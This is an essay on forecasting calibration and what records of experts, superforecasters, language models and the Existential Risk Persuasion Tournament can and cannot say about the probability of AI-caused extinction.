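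On average, the forecasters were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and it happened 63.3% of the time. The gap was only 2.1 points, even though the sponsors had chosen questions they considered difficult. The forecasters were more overconfident in their extreme forecasts. They were right 90% of the time when they were 95% sure, and only 84% of the time when they were 100% sure.

Moore and colleagues randomly assigned some people to an hour of training and some to online teams of about 15. The training advised forecasters to ask how often similar events had happened, average different opinions, and avoid both overconfidence and excessive caution. It also included a quiz with feedback.

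| | Mean confidence | Share right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training reduced overconfidence by about two points, and the benefit lasted all year. As with the intelligence analysts, most of the reduction (roughly two thirds) came from lower confidence. But accuracy also rose slightly, so the forecasters had not just learned to be more cautious.

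*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) followed the training experiment for four years. Each year, trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 12% better than those of untrained forecasters. The questions changed from year to year and covered many countries and subjects, so the training helped with questions that nobody had practised on.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principle they had used. Forecasts they explained by comparing the event with a class of similar events were especially accurate. This may be partly because people make such comparisons when a good reference class is available, and those questions may be easier. If so, the most useful part of the training may help least with extinction, which has no agreed reference class.

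The tournaments' sponsors also avoided questions when they thought the chance of the event was below 10% or above 90%, and many people put the chance of extinction below 10%. So even a trained forecaster's excellent record on these questions is little evidence of whether their 1% for extinction should be 0.1% or 5%.

### The argument that no finding applies without feedback

Someone could extend the Cosmos Institute's point about missing feedback and say that no finding about calibration applies to extinction.

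The lack of feedback would make all the calibration findings irrelevant to human extinction only if they all depended on feedback. The good calibration of weather forecasters probably does, but the standard finding of overconfidence does not. In a typical quiz experiment, volunteers answer all the questions before they learn how they did. The extinction question lacks feedback too, so that is no reason to set the quiz results aside.

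Good calibration may not always need much feedback. In the first month of the tournament, before most forecasters could have seen many results, they were 59% confident and right 57% of the time. Forecasters with three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one. Moore and colleagues say that if feedback and experience were essential, calibration should have improved over time. They can't tell what made the forecasters so well calibrated from the start. Knowing that someone would score them, or having to give a probability to every possible outcome, may have helped. The forecasters were also unusually well educated and motivated.

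The argument is stronger if feedback includes everything people have learned about a subject before they take the quiz. Gigerenzer and colleagues theorize that such experience keeps people well calibrated on random quiz questions, and nobody has comparable experience of AI-caused extinction. If the theory is right, we have good reason to doubt that overconfidence about extinction is the same size as on those questions. But this doesn't suggest that people have no bias about extinction, and their bias could well be larger.

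### The argument that missing feedback makes overconfidence more likely

The opposite argument is that people are overconfident until feedback corrects this. Nobody gets feedback about extinction, so people are probably overconfident about it.

This argument holds only if overconfidence is the normal state of untrained judgment and not just a product of trick questions. Some evidence from outside quizzes supports this. Pulford and Colman describe an experiment in which people repeatedly judged how professional baseball players would perform, without learning the results. They became more confident with practice but no more accurate. Moore and colleagues cite an experiment in which psychologists became more confident as they read more details of patients' lives, without a matching gain in accuracy. Someone who has read about AI risk for years may likewise have gained more confidence than accuracy,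 whether they have concluded that the danger is great or negligible.

Philip Tetlock's long-running survey of political experts found average overconfidence of 12 points. According to Moore and colleagues, those experts had no training in using probabilities, no rewards for accuracy and no timely feedback. Because all three were missing, we can't tell how much of the overconfidence came from the lack of feedback.

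The argument also holds only if nothing else pushes people towards too much caution, and intelligence analysts are a counterexample. Kelly and Mandel say that analysts seldom get timely feedback on their forecasts, if any. Yet in an earlier analysis of more than 2,000 real intelligence forecasts, Mandel and a colleague found underconfidence. It was greatest where analysts probably faced the most pressure to answer for their judgments, and one explanation is that they hedge to avoid blame.

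Social pressure can therefore outweigh any tendency people have toward overconfidence. Moore and colleagues suggest that experts who appear in the media or sell books have more to gain from bold claims than tournament forecasters do. A person who publishes a probability of extinction might want attention or want to avoid looking foolish, and these motives could push the figure in different directions.

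On balance, the evidence suggests that people who feel very sure that humans will or won't go extinct are generally surer than they should be. The experiments on practice and extra information are especially relevant, because in both cases confidence grew while accuracy didn't. But the analysts' forecasts and the students' underconfidence on easier trivia are reasons to hold this conclusion with only moderate confidence.

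We can't tell from this evidence how large a correction to make. Political experts were 12 points too confident, and students answering easy trivia were 11 points too cautious. One group of analysts made large errors in opposite directions on two tasks about cities. To choose a correction for forecasts of extinction, we would have to know which of these groups and tasks they most resemble. We would also have to assume that the bias is no larger on a question where nobody has relevant experience.

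People can try to correct themselves without feedback. Pulford and Colman describe an experiment by Asher Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which volunteers wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each possible answer. The volunteers became very well calibrated at all levels of confidence except the highest. Anyone can do the same for questions about extinction, but it may not help people with the most extreme views, and many people who write about AI risk have already considered the main arguments on both sides.

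Without feedback, though, people can't find out whether they have corrected enough. The calibration researchers knew that people tend to be overconfident and still overshot by about 7 points, which they found out only by marking their answers. Suppose two people both give extinction a 90% chance, but one has already come down from 97% after reading about overconfidence and the other has never heard of it. A further cut to 80% might be right for the second person and too much for the first, and neither will ever have marked answers about extinction to check.

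## Records of long-range forecasts

Extinction forecasts often cover decades, whereas most of the forecasts described so far came due within about a year. Some long-range forecasts about other subjects are now old enough to score, so researchers can study the effect of horizon on its own. These records could show whether calibration gets worse as the horizon grows, and whether the best short-range forecasters are also the best at long range.

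### Why most old forecasts are no help

There are few records of long-range forecasts. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) describes a search, on behalf of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, for past forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. Muehlhauser learned little from them. Many were too vague to mark as right or wrong. One from 1964 predicted that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which that came true depends on whether wide access means thousands of users or billions. Other forecasts were precise, but nobody had published the figures needed to check them. For a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000, the available sources covered other years but not 2000.

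Even checkable forecasts rarely came with a probability, so we can't use them to measure calibration. Most exercises also lacked a simple baseline, such as an extension of the past trend, so we can't tell whether the forecasts were difficult. As far as Muehlhauser could find, nobody connected with the best-known exercises later checked the results.

Without a full set of scored forecasts, both sides of the debate about whether long-range forecasting works rely on a few examples, either predictions that look prescient or ones that failed badly.

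### Experts up to five years ahead

Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems in a twenty-year study of political experts, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts gave probabilities for precisely worded questions with a complete list of possible answers, such as whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. Specialists struggled to beat either experts from other fields or forecasts that extended past frequencies. Accuracy fell as the horizon grew, at a rate that varied by region, period and subject.

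Muehlhauser notes that the accuracy of expert forecasts in the study declined towards chance, but by less than he had assumed, though people sometimes cite the study as evidence that accuracy falls to chance within five years. Most of the forecasts classed as long-term were for only three to five years ahead, so the study can't show that forecasting over ten or 25 years is futile.

### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years ahead

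Tetlock had also collected some longer-range forecasts, and by 2022 all those covering 25 years or less had come due. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power, and back the claim with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same for a slightly different list, and also answered 40 questions about whether a border would move or a region would break away. Forecasters counted as experts on a subject if they had worked on it professionally. The forecasters had little time and spent about a minute on each country.

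The table compares their Brier scores with those of an imaginary forecaster who gives every country the same probability, equal to the share that actually changed. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so this is a demanding baseline.

| Questions | Horizon | Share that changed | Baseline | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
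| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

All the scores, including the baseline's, get worse over time, partly because more countries had changed by the later dates, which makes the outcomes harder to guess. The nuclear experts' error was two thirds lower than the baseline's at ten years and one half lower at 25. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third lower than the baseline's at ten years and about an eighth lower at 25. Skill therefore declined at longer horizons on both subjects, but much faster on borders.

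Experts on nuclear weapons forecast better than non-experts at every horizon, while experts on borders never did. The nuclear experts' advantage came mainly from discrimination. Looking 25 years ahead, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to the rest, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that expertise helped more with nuclear weapons because engineers understand how to build a bomb much better than political scientists understand why countries break up.

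Every group was well calibrated on every subject. Across all horizons, the calibration part of the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.002 or 0.003, so the typical gap was about 5 percentage points. However, 65% of all the forecasts were zero, and many of these were for countries such as Sweden, which few people expected to build a bomb. Forecasters also answered in steps of 10 percentage points and were told to round anything below 5% down to zero. Someone who thought a risk was 4% and someone who thought it was one in a million therefore gave the same answer, so this record can't help us choose between low estimates of extinction risk.

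Looking 25 years ahead, forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by about 6 points on average and underestimated border changes by about 3. These biases would call for opposite corrections to a forecast of AI-caused extinction.

The nuclear result depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared themselves nuclear powers, though Pakistan and North Korea count twice because they were on both lists. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. That forecast was impressive, but the experts were following existing weapons programmes, and several other countries had already built nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues say that they chose easy questions in a "placid period of history".

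They also checked whether each person's forecasts for different horizons were consistent. If an event has a constant probability *f* in each period, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

A constant risk of 10% every five years adds up to 41% over 25 years. When forecasters gave 10% or more for the first five years, their figures for later dates were mostly lower than a constant risk implied, and the nuclear experts came closest to it. People who give a probability of extinction by 2030 and another by 2100 could make the same mistake. But someone who expects the danger to peak when AI first surpasses people has a good reason not to assume a constant risk.

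### Why longer forecasts can look more accurate

Forecasting websites have collected many more forecasts than Tetlock did, though few of them look far ahead. Dillon's *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* analyses 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a site for hobbyists. The average Brier score was 0.162 for predictions less than a year ahead and 0.140 for those more than five years ahead, so the longer forecasts seem to have been more accurate. On Metaculus, a stricter site that combines its users' forecasts, the score worsened from 0.151 for forecasts less than a year ahead to 0.169 for those more than two years ahead.

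The averages at different time ranges cover different questions. People rarely ask who will win a particular football match ten years from now, but they do ask whether some drastic change will happen by then, and the answer is usually no. Suppose that forecasts on hard questions score 0.20 at one year and 0.25 at five (lower is better), while forecasts on easy questions score 0.02 and 0.05. If 80% of the one-year forecasts but only 20% of the five-year forecasts are on hard questions, the average improves from 0.164 to 0.090, even though the five-year forecasts are less accurate on both kinds of question.

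niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, got around this by comparing forecasts on the same question. On both sites, forecasts made closer to the outcome were more accurate. This confirms that forecasting gets harder with distance, but it doesn't tell us how accurate a 30-year forecast would be. According to *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, only eight Metaculus questions had forecasts that anyone could score five years before the outcome.

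On both sites, things happened less often than people predicted, and the gap was larger for forecasts that looked further ahead. Dillon fitted a correction to the PredictionBook data but warned readers not to rely on it. For forecasts more than five years ahead, the correction multiplies the stated probability by about 0.86 and then subtracts 11 percentage points, so 50% becomes 32%.

The same correction gives inconsistent results for long-range forecasts of extinction. It turns a 10% chance of extinction into a negative number, but it turns a 90% chance of survival, which is the same forecast, into 66%, leaving a 34% chance of extinction. The correction depends on how people word the questions, and on these sites they mostly ask whether some change will happen. Extinction would also be a change, so forecasts of it may be too high for the same reason. But to know whether they are, we would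 need to know that extinction is about as unlikely as the other changes people asked about, which again depends on the choice of reference class.

### Energy costs

Many forecasts of extinction rely on forecasts of how quickly technology will improve, and researchers have scored some of these technology forecasts. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of predicting the cost of six energy technologies in 2019: asking experts for a range, and using a simple statistical rule such as Wright's law. Under Wright's law, the cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If that percentage is 20%, three doublings cut the cost roughly in half.

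The statistical ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the statistical middle estimates were closer to it. Experts' ranges for 2030 are also generally narrower than the statistical ones. These results fit the laboratory finding that people's ranges are much too narrow, and suggest that specialists have the same problem when they forecast years ahead in their own field.

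Both methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. For example, *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind power costs fell much faster than experts had predicted in 2015, so five years later experts expected costs in 2050 to be half what the earlier survey had predicted. Sarma and colleagues report a similar shift among surveyed AI researchers, whose median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. This is a change of opinion rather than a scored forecast, so it doesn't show that the newer date is right.

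We can't conclude from this study that people underestimate technological progress in general, because it covers a single period and a group of related technologies, as one of its authors told CMCC (*Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*). Policies that favoured clean energy probably made most of the forecasts wrong in the same direction, so the six technologies are closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

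Later work suggests that experts are more useful when they aren't asked to forecast costs directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers then use the costs of earlier technologies with similar ratings to produce a range. For three technologies with known costs, the ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83–100%. A similar method for extinction would need earlier cases with similar ratings and known outcomes.

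### When more capable forecasters do worse

In the nuclear forecasts, the experts did better than the non-experts at every horizon, but a ranking can reverse as the horizon grows. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found such a reversal among language models. They ranked nearly 30 models by an index of their results on standard tests and checked whether the more capable ones made better forecasts.

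In one experiment, computer players competed in a strategy game in which civilisations grow and fight wars. The researchers stopped each game partway through, gave the models a report on its state, and had them forecast quantities such as a civilisation's population or treasury at seven later points in the game. For each quantity, the models gave five percentiles, from the 10th (a figure with an estimated 10% chance of being too high) to the 90th.

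In another experiment, the models saw 12 weeks of rising numbers from an American measles season and had to continue the series, without being told what the numbers represented. The 1,339 series each covered one state in one season between 1928 and 1962, before there was a vaccine. The researchers did not select seasons by how severe they turned out to be.

The table shows rank correlations between capability and accuracy. A positive number means that more capable models did better.

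| Forecasts | Shortest horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Game, all percentiles | +.67 | −.42 |
| Game, 90th percentile, quantities that often fell | +.78 | −.57 |
| Measles, all percentiles | +.64 | −.42 |
| Measles, 90th percentile | +.63 | −.44 |

For measles, the shortest horizon was two weeks and the long one was 16. The correlation had fallen to zero by about eight weeks.

The reversal came from the upper end of the forecasts. More capable models were better at detecting explosive growth in a series, so they raised their 90th percentile to allow for further growth. Their 10th percentile hardly changed. When the growth ended, their 90th percentile was far above the outcome, which made their scores much worse.

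This follows from the scoring rule, which sets the penalty at 0.1 times the distance between the outcome and the forecast 90th percentile if the outcome is lower, and 0.9 times the distance if it is higher. Suppose one model puts the 90th percentile for weekly cases at 300 and another puts it at 3,000. If the epidemic fades to 100 cases, the first model's penalty is 20 and the second's is 290. If it reaches 2,500, the first model's penalty is 1,980 and the second's is 50. The higher forecast therefore has the lower average penalty if growth continues more than about 12% of the time.

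Only 21% of measles outcomes at 16 weeks fell below the models' 90th percentiles, when 90% should have. The more capable models came closer to 90%, so they were better calibrated on this measure. Their average scores were worse, however, because the score also depends on how far off a forecast is, and some of their forecasts were far too high.

To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health measure reduced transmission. More capable models did worse on these, with a correlation of −.62. In a control set where the numbers rose in a straight line before a sudden drop, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +.61. An appendix describes the control result as null, but either way the ranking did not reverse. The reversal therefore depended on exponential growth before the drop, not on the drop alone.

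Differences between developers don't explain the result either. Within Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the larger model made worse long-range forecasts of simulated epidemics than the smaller one. The extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant made both models' forecasts worse. It increased the error at least tenfold on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. It never increased the error that much on series that grew in a straight line.

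Knowing the subject helped only sometimes. When the researchers told the models that they were looking at COVID-19 cases in a particular country, the more capable models again did better. Naming the country and period did not improve forecasts of hyperinflation, although models could nearly always describe the crisis when asked directly. In one answer about Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation, then gave a median forecast about seven million times higher than the actual outcome.

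### Why yes-or-no scores hid the reversal

Most tests of forecasting by language models use yes-or-no questions, and the more capable models still did better on those. In the game, the correlation between capability and performance was +.45 on questions such as whether a treasury would be larger at a later turn. The researchers then converted the models' percentile forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts by calculating the probability that each quantity would exceed its median across all the games. The correlation was +.50, although the same forecasts had produced a negative correlation before.

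The score for the full forecast is in effect the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. Let *F*(*z*) be the probability that the forecast gives to an outcome of at most *z*. If the actual outcome is *y*, the score is

∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1[*y* ≤ *z*])² d*z*,

where the bracketed term is 1 if *y* is at most *z* and 0 otherwise. A single yes-or-no question tests only one value of *z*. If the question is whether cases will exceed 200, it makes little difference whether a model's 90th percentile is 300 or 3,000. The overshoot adds error only at thresholds far above the outcome, and few people ask about those.

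The ranking held up on ordinary yes-or-no questions, which limits what the finding implies for extinction, since extinction is also a yes-or-no question. But the thresholds in those questions were within the usual range of outcomes, while extinction would be far outside anything people have experienced. The reversal is more directly relevant to forecasts of how capable AI will become, which often extend a rapidly growing trend. People who understand that trend best may make the best forecasts for next year but the worst for 2050 if the trend breaks. If it continues, they may be the only ones to get 2050 right.

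We also don't know whether people behave like these models. The researchers ranked the models by general ability, which is different from ranking people by their past forecasts. The correlations are uncertain too. The correlation of −.42 in the game has a 95% range of −.72 to −.02, and leaving out three models from one developer halves the measles correlation at 16 weeks. The reversal also appeared for COVID-19, American house prices and hyperinflation, but the researchers picked those cases because they knew the growth had broken. The longest of these forecasts covered four years, and the measles forecasts covered only weeks. At most, the study shows that a ranking from short-range questions can reverse on longer ones, so anyone who relies on such a ranking for extinction needs some reason to think it still holds there.

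### Outcomes without precedent

Every outcome in these records had happened before in some form. Countries had tested nuclear weapons, borders had moved, technologies had become cheaper and epidemics had ended. We can use the records to estimate how quickly skill declines with horizon and to check whether a ranking lasts, but not to measure how much harder forecasting becomes when there are no past cases.

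Tetlock's forecasters came closest to such a case with a question about nuclear war. In 1997 they estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. No country had done so since 1945. On average, the experts on nuclear weapons gave 5% for 10 years and 11% for 25, while the other forecasters gave 13% and 18%. There was no nuclear war, so the experts got better scores.

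Tetlock and colleagues then calculated what the scores would have been if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The experts' average Brier score would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73, so one event would have reversed the ranking. We can't tell from the actual history which group was closer to the truth. Even with a 5% risk every year, there would have been a 28% chance of 25 years without a nuclear war.

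Even if we trust the experts because they did better on nuclear proliferation, their record doesn't help us choose between the two groups' longer-range forecasts of nuclear war, which are nearly the same. Over 50 years, the experts gave nuclear war an average chance of 29% and the others gave it 30%. Over 100 years, the figures were 40% and 42%.

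## A tournament that asked both kinds of question

To find out whether people who forecast well over a year or two view extinction differently from people who forecast badly, researchers have to ask the same people both short-term questions and questions about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) did this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT).

Shortly before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explained in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* why ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk. Participants wait too long to learn how accurate they were, and short-run events that indicate what will happen in the long run are hard to find. The XPT therefore combined questions about the next two years with questions about 2030, 2050 and 2100, and rewarded people for more than accuracy.

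### Participants, stages and prizes

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Williams, in a post on its biological questions, reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, in a post on its AI questions, reverses these numbers, but also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI extinction, so there can't have been only 80.

The superforecasters had earned that label in earlier research or had come near the top of later short-range tournaments. FRI found the experts by advertising and by contacting academic departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. About 30 of them were experts on AI, but they were not a representative sample of AI researchers. Readers discussing *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quote figures from FRI's full report showing that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters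 had attended an effective altruism meetup. Many people in that movement worry about AI risk. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts alone.
2. They joined a team of their own kind (superforecasters with superforecasters, experts with experts), discussed the questions and could change their forecasts.
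3. FRI merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and they argued and revised again.
4. Each merged team saw the forecasts and arguments of other teams, and its members could make final changes.

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, counts 59 questions, while FRI counts 172, probably because many questions covered several dates. FRI offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030. For later dates, it rewarded people who correctly predicted other participants' forecasts, because the outcomes were too far off to wait for. It also gave prizes for good written explanations.

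### The estimates

The table shows the median forecasts Hadshar reports. Extinction here means that AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Catastrophe means AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Each ratio is the experts' figure divided by the superforecasters'.

| Forecasts made in 2022 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
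| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Ratio | 200 | 37 | 8 |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Ratio | 35 | 7 | 6 |

Participants stopped updating these forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the figures may not match what they think now.

The smallest figures may also depend on how FRI asked for them. In an FRI post on future research, Morris notes that people often treat a tiny probability as zero but overweight it when asked to think about it. When FRI surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. An FRI employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most of the experts already had settled views.

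Whether we believe the experts or the superforecasters matters a great deal. Clancy used the XPT to study whether faster science is good for the world, given that it could help people engineer deadly viruses. On the experts' figures, the danger could outweigh the benefits for anyone who thinks the long-run future is worth more than a century of present welfare. On the superforecasters' figures, faster science is good unless the long-run future is worth vastly more than that. Clancy leaned towards the superforecasters before any of the tournament's questions had been scored.

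### Months of argument

Discussion did not bring the two groups together, though FRI had expected it to. Participants wrote more than five million words, but Morris reports that on the questions where they had disagreed most, including extinction by AI, they disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the start.

Some participants later blamed the format. They had argued in slow comment threads with a dozen or so mostly anonymous people, and one had often forgotten the details of a question by the time replies arrived. One also wondered whether the teams had made people stubborn.

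But a better format might not have closed the gap, because sharing an argument doesn't necessarily bring two people closer. Suppose a superforecaster at 0.38% and an expert at 3% hear the same new argument, and both decide it doubles the odds of extinction. The superforecaster moves to 0.76% and the expert to 5.8%, and the expert's odds are still eight times as high.

They would converge only if each treated the other's opinion itself as evidence. If they gave the two opinions equal weight on the log-odds scale, they would meet at about 1%. The superforecaster might object that people who already fear AI are more likely to become experts on its dangers, and the expert might object that superforecasters know little about AI.

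### Extreme about 2100 but not about the near future

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. These participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. Karger and colleagues suggest a psychological explanation: people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when the result is less likely to embarrass them.

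If this is right, people would show restraint on questions that someone will soon score but not on questions about extinction, so their restraint on the scored questions would tell us little about their answers on extinction.

A less psychological explanation is that long-range questions leave more room for people to disagree. Suppose one person thinks AI has a 0.01% chance of causing extinction each year, and another thinks the chance is 1%. Over two years, their forecasts are 0.02% and 2%, and both look moderate. Over the 78 years to 2100, they are 0.8% and 54%. The second person now looks extreme, though their view hasn't changed. The real gap could widen even faster, because people who fear AI mostly fear systems nobody has built yet.

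The short-range questions also had different subjects. Many were about things like spending on computing power, where everyone could look at the same recent trend. Commenters on FRI's announcement quote its finding that the participants most and least concerned about AI agreed to a surprising degree on 45 shorter-run indicators. They may have agreed because the results were due soon, or because the indicators had little to do with what the two sides disagreed about.

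A fairer comparison is between forecasts of one event at different dates, as in the table above. If the prospect of being scored restrained participants, the two groups should be closest on 2030, the only one of the three dates for which FRI would reward accuracy. They are closest in percentage points, with a gap on AI extinction of 0.02 points for 2030 and 2.6 points for 2100. But the ratio between their forecasts is larger for 2030, when the experts' figure is 200 times the superforecasters', than for 2100, when it is eight times. The ratio also falls between those dates for engineered pathogens, though by less. Clancy reports that the experts put the chance of one killing more than 1% of humanity at five times the superforecasters' figure for 2030 and under three times for 2100.

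I wouldn't count the ratios as a refutation, since a score like Brier's barely distinguishes 0.02% from 0.0001%, and a forecast of 0.02% wouldn't embarrass anyone. They also compare experts with superforecasters, whereas Karger and colleagues singled out the most worried participants. But the ratios do show that the disagreement about AI wasn't limited to questions where feedback was far off.

Williams reports that the experts gave much higher estimates than the superforecasters for extinction by pathogens, but fairly similar ones for particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks and attacks with biological weapons. This pattern suggests a cause other than distance in time. Either people weren't connecting their overall estimate to its parts, or the experts had in mind routes that FRI hadn't asked about.

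The worried participants' mistake about other people's forecasts is better evidence for Karger and colleagues' view, because having more room to disagree doesn't by itself make anyone misjudge how much others agree with them. The mistake could still be innocent, since someone who finds an argument convincing can reasonably expect it to convince others. But this explanation is weaker for a participant who had already seen the others' forecasts and spent months failing to persuade them.

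Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks, which neither explanation easily accounts for. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from how readily people believe in disasters in general, much as some people in the laboratory were confident about everything.

An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by giving everyone the same long-range question and telling a random half that a panel would soon judge their reasoning. If Karger and colleagues are right, that half should give less extreme answers. Until someone runs it, I think their explanation is plausible but unproven. It also applies to low estimates, because a superforecaster who said 0.38% won't soon be embarrassed either, so it gives us no reason to correct only the high ones.

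### Scoring the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute published the scores that September, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises them. AI had advanced much faster than either group expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

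| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Sarma and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment, run by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023, in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks including MATH.

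The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four results, each time giving a probability two to four times as high. We shouldn't count these as four separate pieces of evidence, because all four results came from one wave of progress in language models. If they had been independent, we could multiply the ratios, and the evidence that the experts were better forecasters of AI would be about 65 to 1. If they amount to a single surprise, it is more like 3 to 1.

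Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

So the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, and were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. If the groups generally differ this way, their relative accuracy depends on how many of the questions are about things that changed quickly. We also can't apply a general correction for underestimating technology, because the energy forecasts described earlier were too pessimistic about progress and these climate forecasts were too optimistic.

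The groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Yet individual participants, on average, failed to beat two simple rules. One predicts that nothing will change, and the other extends the current trend. FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median only just beat the no-change rule and didn't beat the trend rule.

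The no-change rule's accuracy does not justify using it for extinction. The rule predicts survival every year, so it will have a perfect record for as long as anyone is alive to check it, whether the risk is one in a million or one in ten.

### What the missing correlation can show

FRI then checked whether participants who were more accurate on the short-run questions gave different estimates of the long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

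This undermines the argument that we should prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3% because superforecasters are better forecasters. They weren't better on the questions that FRI has scored, so those results give us no reason to expect them to be better on extinction. Someone could still appeal to the superforecasters' records in earlier tournaments, which were mostly about geopolitics and economics, but they would have to explain why those records matter more for AI than the results of this one.

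The result is weaker as evidence that forecasting skill has nothing to do with estimates of extinction, for several reasons.

There were few questions, and many were related, so luck had a large effect on the scores. Even with all 169 participants, an observed correlation of zero has a 95% range of about −.15 to .15, and the range for the underlying correlation is wider because the scores are noisy. Suppose, as a guess, that 30% of the variation in accuracy scores reflected lasting skill and 90% of the variation in risk estimates reflected lasting opinion. Spearman's correction then widens the range to about −.29 to .29. At one end of that range, the more skilled of two randomly chosen participants would have about a 59% chance of giving the higher risk estimate, and at the other end, the same chance of giving the lower one. We can therefore rule out a strong relationship, but not a modest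 one.

The participants were also nearly all good forecasters, which would shrink any correlation. If skill varied only half as much among the participants as among people in general, a correlation of .40 in the general population would fall to about .21 in the tournament. FRI could look for a relationship in a wider group by including the public, but the public also differ from the participants in how much they have thought about AI.

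FRI's scores measure accuracy, which depends on both calibration and discrimination. A forecaster who always says 90% and is right 80% of the time has a Brier score of about 0.17, and so does one who always says 78% and is right 78% of the time, although the first is overconfident and the second is perfectly calibrated. The lack of a correlation between accuracy and extinction estimates therefore doesn't show whether well-calibrated people give higher or lower estimates than overconfident people.

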